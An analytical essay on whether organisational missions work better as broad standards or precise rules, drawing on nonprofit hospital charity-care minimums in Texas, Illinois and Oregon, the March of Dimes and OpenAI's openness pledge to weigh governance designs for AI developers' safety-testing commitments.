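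A rule is safer than a standard when people already understand a danger and can't reverse the harm, while a standard is safer when nobody has foreseen the situation. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour forbids driving harmlessly at 35 on an empty road but permits driving at 30 in fog, which is dangerous. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" can fit both cases, but only if whoever applies it is well informed and impartial, and only if a late decision is still useful. If a model helps someone make a weapon, a ruling two years later that its release was unreasonable will not undo the harm.

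Some of the decisions that matter most to AI developers are unforeseen and irreversible. Someone has to apply the standard to these decisions before the company acts, and courts seldom do that.

Hardly anyone can go to court to enforce a mission like "benefit all of humanity," so the managers who are supposed to obey it decide for themselves what it requires and whether they have met it.

### What a broad mission allows

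Some scholars consider vagueness useful. Eric Eisenberg, who studies communication in organisations, argued in 1984 that clarity is a poor test of whether an organisation communicates well, because its members have several goals that often conflict. Deliberate vagueness, which he called strategic ambiguity, lets people support the same principle while disagreeing about what it means. It also makes change easier, since an organisation can change what it does without first retracting earlier statements.

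A mission to benefit humanity can attract both people who want fast releases and people who want long tests, though they would probably not agree on a more specific one. The difficulty comes when the company has to choose between them. Eisenberg's third claim, that ambiguity preserves privileged positions, suggests that the side with more power will prevail. Markham's 1996 case study of a small design company, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication*, takes up this problem. Employees may not feel free to express their views to people with power over them, even though ambiguity is supposed to encourage many viewpoints.

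Vagueness may do more harm in some documents than in others. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a study of a cooperative, found that vague job descriptions left key positions unable to function and caused a crisis. Vague bylaws, however, let the members reinterpret the cooperative's goals and make the changes it needed to become solvent. This suggests that an organisation should define duties precisely but leave its purpose open to interpretation. But a member who cared most about the old goals could have called these changes mission drift, because the cooperative reinterpreted its purpose to suit its finances.

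The March of Dimes, an American charity, is the classic case of an organisation that outlived its mission. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* quotes its purpose as "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio. According to the March of Dimes' own history, 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine. After the vaccine was licensed in April 1955, new cases fell from tens of thousands to a handful.

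The foundation now had thousands of volunteers and almost no polio to fight. David Sills of Columbia University studied them in *The Volunteers* (1957). e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes how success raised the question of what would happen to the volunteers' energy and devotion once they had done the job.

Basil O'Connor, who headed the foundation, had been preparing an answer for five years when he announced a new programme in July 1958. *Toward Greater Victories*, a newspaper report of the time, describes the aim as an organised force "flexible enough" to take on new health problems, beginning with arthritis and birth defects. Baghdady and Maddock's (2008) case study in the Review reports that the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support after it broadened its mission. It recovered once it narrowed the mission to birth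 defects.

Some donors had presumably given because they feared polio, and would have left whatever the foundation did next. Even so, the case supports being able to replace a mission more than it supports having a broad one. The foundation did badly with a broad mission and recovered with a second specific one. It also knew when it needed a change because anyone could count polio cases, whereas a company that exists to benefit humanity will never have to ask whether it has finished.

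OpenAI's early promise of openness is a stronger argument for a broad mission. When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said they would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later Sutskever wrote to his fellow founder Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to advanced AI, because an unscrupulous person with enough computing power could use published work to build something unsafe. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said publicly that safety and security concerns would probably reduce what it published.

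If the founders were right about the danger, an enforceable promise to publish everything would have forced them to choose between facing a lawsuit and giving dangerous methods to strangers. People still disagree about whether they were right. Secrecy also protected technology that OpenAI later sold, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change was for safety. Sutskever's message adds to the doubt because in it he recommended sharing everything for the time being, partly to help with recruitment. OpenAI still listed openness in its tax return for 2016, when at least two founders already expected to retreat from it. A promise to publish unless an independent panel judged the work dangerous would have allowed the same retreat, but only if OpenAI had convinced the panel.

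### Hospitals and "community benefit"

Vague and precise obligations can be compared in American nonprofit hospitals, which the federal government judges by a vague standard while a few states also set a minimum. The federal standard used to be tighter. Tran (2026), in *The State of Charity Care in the United States*, explains that from 1956 a tax-exempt hospital had to treat people who could not pay "to the extent of its financial ability". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later ruled that hospitals giving free care to fewer than 5 percent of their patients did not qualify for the exemption.

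In 1965 Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. Some experts thought that free care would soon be unnecessary, and hospitals lobbied for a looser test for tax exemption. In 1969 the IRS adopted a new test, "community benefit", which requires a hospital to promote the health of a broad class of people in its community. The ruling listed six signs of community benefit, including an emergency room open to all and a board drawn from the community, but made none of them decisive. It described a model hospital that passed the test even though, except in emergencies, it ordinarily sent patients who couldn't pay to other hospitals.

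The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration concluded in *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025) that neither hospitals nor the IRS can easily tell how much benefit is enough. Some of the six signs no longer distinguish one hospital from another, because a 1986 law requires every hospital that takes Medicare patients to treat emergencies. IRS staff review about 3,000 hospitals every three years without contacting them. In fiscal year 2024, the IRS completed nine examinations from these reviews, and six ended with no change. Congress's audit office, the GAO, identified 30 hospitals that had reported no spending on community benefits in 2016. Two national hospital associations told the inspector general that they supported the standard's flexibility.

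Whether the public gets good value from nonprofit hospitals' tax exemption depends on which benefits one counts. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026) cites estimates for 2021 of $37.4 billion in tax benefits, $15.7 billion in charity care (free or discounted treatment) and $94 billion in community benefits of all kinds. The hospitals gave back 42 percent of their tax benefits if only charity care counts, and about 250 percent if all community benefits count.

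It is unclear whether the standard has increased free treatment. One study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that nonprofit hospitals spent $2.30 of every $100 in expenses on charity care, while for-profit hospitals, which have no such exemption, spent $3.80. Another, which adjusted for hospital size, location and teaching status, found no significant difference overall.

Hospitals can also do good in ways besides free treatment. Tran reports that the University of Chicago Medical Center spent $24.1 million on charity care in 2023 and twice as much on medical research. A remote rural hospital may help its community most by staying open. The federal standard allows for both, and it may reflect what communities need better than any single number could. But it is still poorly suited to identifying hospitals that provide very little benefit of any kind.

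### The Texas minimum

In 1993, Texas introduced a numerical standard for nonprofit hospitals' state tax exemption. A hospital can keep the exemption by spending at least 5 percent of its net patient revenue, the money it receives for treating people, on community benefits, including at least 4 percent on charity care and the unpaid costs of treating poor patients in government programmes. The Texas Health and Safety Code offers two alternatives. A hospital can spend at least the value of its tax benefits, excluding federal income tax, on these two kinds of care, or show that the amount it provides is "reasonable".

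Texas hospitals can thus choose between a rule and a standard. The Texas Hospital Association's *Charity Care and Community Benefit in Texas* (2026) reports that only about 5 percent choose the standard, the "reasonable" option, each year. Although a standard gives a hospital more freedom, a numerical rule lets its managers know in advance that they have complied.

All 127 nonprofit hospitals subject to the minimum met it in 2024. Together they spent 162 percent more than the 4 percent test required. Tran, who wants Congress to adopt a minimum, also points out that charity care came to 8.1 percent of expenses at Texas nonprofit hospitals in 2019, against a national average of 2.4 percent. But the hospitals exceed the minimum by so much that it probably isn't why most of them spend what they do. Texas has the lowest rate of health insurance in the country, so its hospitals would see many patients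 who can't pay, with or without a minimum.

*Do non-profit hospitals provide more charity care* (Kennedy, Burney and colleagues, 2010) compared spending before and after the law, using financial data from 1992 to 1997. The result was less favorable to the law, as average spending did not rise. Hospitals that had been spending less than 4 percent raised their spending to meet the threshold, but they made up less than a fifth of the sample. Hospitals that had been spending more than 4 percent reduced theirs, although this fall was only marginally significant.

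A later change in the law gives better evidence that some hospitals treated the minimum as a target. In 1995 Texas let hospitals deduct bad debts when calculating their revenue, which lowered the minimum they had to spend. Hospitals with higher profit margins then cut their charity care, even though they could presumably best afford it.

Rothbart and Yoon (2019), in *Holding Hospitals Accountable*, object that studies of the Texas law followed only nonprofit hospitals, all of which had to comply. Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the effect of the law from other changes in the industry. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, because a hospital that spends unusually little or unusually much one year will tend to spend closer to its usual amount the next.

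Rothbart and Yoon avoided the first problem in Illinois, where a 2012 law required nonprofit hospitals to provide charity care worth at least as much as their property tax exemption. They compared these hospitals with for-profit and public hospitals that the law didn't cover. *Oregon Not-for-Profit Hospital Community Benefit Policy* (Santos, Young and colleagues, 2025) studies a newer approach, in which Oregon calculates a separate minimum for each hospital and expects more from those in good financial health, partly to stop generous hospitals from cutting back to a shared minimum.

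| | Texas | Illinois | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4% of net patient revenue | Property tax saved | Set for each hospital |
| Hospitals that had spent least | Rose to the minimum | Some evidence of a rise | Less charity care, more subsidised services |
| Hospitals that had spent most | Fell, marginally significant | Gap with the lowest narrowed | No change |
| Average | No rise | No rise | No change in total |

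The Oregon results are preliminary because Santos and colleagues had only one year of data after the minimums took effect, and the pandemic had disrupted hospitals' finances. They found no race to the bottom, but suggest that the state may have set the minimums too low. Nationally, *Community benefit and tax exemption levels* found no association in 2019 between whether a state had a minimum and how hospitals' community spending compared with their tax breaks.

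The best-supported effect of a minimum is on the organisations that were doing least. That would disappoint a legislature that wanted more free care overall, but it could be very useful among AI developers, where one careless company might do more harm than several careful ones could prevent. A minimum for total spending also leaves organisations free to choose how to divide the money. Oregon's lowest spenders moved money from one kind of benefit to another that patients with medical debts might value less.

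### Combining breadth and precision

An organisation can keep a broad purpose and add a firmer constraint to it. Five ways of doing this differ in how much freedom they take away and in who could abuse them.

| Design | Cost in flexibility | Who could abuse it | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad purpose with specific, dated objectives | An outdated objective may bind until its date | Managers who choose easy objectives | The Chesapeake Bay Foundation's ten-year targets |
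| Revision only with independent consent or public reasons | Delay, and perhaps refusal of a change the organisation needs | Guardians who share the managers' interests, or managers who publish a pretext | OpenAI's restructuring (consent); Anthropic's dropped pause (reasons) |
| Numerical floors | Money or time goes to what counts, even if something else would do more good | Lobbyists who keep the floor low, and organisations that count generously | Hospitals in Texas, Illinois and Oregon |
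| Outside verification | Little, apart from waiting for results | Companies that restrict access, and assessors who want to be invited back | METR's work at Anthropic |
| A duty to explain departures | Very little | Companies that offer stock excuses | British listed companies |

The last design comes from Britain in the early 1990s, where listed companies must follow a code of good governance or explain why they have not. It suits a mission because a company can make an exception while keeping the rule, so readers can still see how far the company has moved from it. But the explanation needs an audience with some power over the company, and the rest of humanity lacks the power that shareholders have.

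Most of these designs work poorly alone. The IRS has reviewed hospitals for years, but outside review achieves little without a definite standard to check against. Dated objectives are just as weak if managers can rewrite them just before they are due, as AI developers have done with several larger promises. A developer that wanted to bind itself would therefore need at least one specific commitment, someone outside the company to verify it, and someone other than its managers to approve any change.

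Kaplow's point about frequency helps to decide where a detailed rule is worth writing and where a general standard is better. A developer launches models many times, so working out minimum requirements for testing them is worth the effort. It may have to decide only once whether to merge with a rival, and a detailed rule written in advance would probably fit that decision badly. For such a decision, it is better to have an independent body apply a general standard before the company acts, although this depends on the body having good members.

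The states also made their rules less rigid. In Oregon, a hospital has 30 days to challenge its minimum if meeting it would cause serious financial hardship. A Texas hospital that misses its minimum can make up the difference the following year, but only once every five years. Making up a shortfall later works better for money than for safety, because a developer that skips half its tests on one model can't repair the damage by testing the next one twice as long.

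### A rival takes the lead

Suppose a developer has been testing a new model for 20 days when a rival announces that it will release a far more capable one in three weeks, with weak safeguards. The developer's model is good at finding flaws in software, so releasing it now might help people repair their systems before attackers get hold of the rival's model. It would also bring in customers. The table gives three versions of the developer's mission and what each would allow.

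| Version | Mission | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. | Release now, finish testing, or offer to help the rival |
| Intermediate | Widen access to AI, but never by seriously raising the risk of catastrophe. Independent trustees decide disputed cases within 14 days and publish their reasons. | Whatever the trustees accept |
| Precise | Test every new model for 60 days before anyone outside uses it. By 2030, reach 20 of every 100 people in poorer countries each week. | Wait another 40 days |

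The broad mission allows the developer to act the same afternoon. Executives who want the sales and executives who fear the attackers will both recommend the release, and nobody will know afterwards which group prevailed. Even if testing would have revealed a serious fault on day 35, nobody could show that the company had broken a promise.

Under the precise mission, the developer releases its model 19 days after its rival does. Until then, it can't give the model even to the few people who maintain the software that hospitals and banks run on. The target for poorer countries doesn't help, because whoever wrote it was thinking about access, not rivals. Managers determined to release the model could call it an update to an old one and claim that the rule didn't apply.

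But the rival may have exaggerated, in which case the 60-day rule will have kept the developer from rushing out a half-tested model for no reason. Companies are most tempted to cut testing short when a competitor seems to be ahead, so an automatic exception for that situation would remove the rule just when it mattered. Anthropic's old commitment to pause had such an exception.

The intermediate mission could produce the best result. A week before the rival's launch, the trustees might give a few hundred software maintainers immediate access to the model and make everyone else wait. To do that, they would need to understand the test results within 14 days, relying mostly on evidence from the company. They would also have to agree on what "seriously" means. If most of them were also directors of the company, this mission would work much like the broad one.

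The developer could instead keep the 60-day rule for public releases and let the trustees approve earlier access for a named group and a stated purpose. This would cover the software maintainers without allowing an ordinary launch. Managers might still ask for an exception every time. A limit of one exception every five years, borrowed from Texas, would make them save it for a real emergency, but it would not help with a second emergency in the same year.
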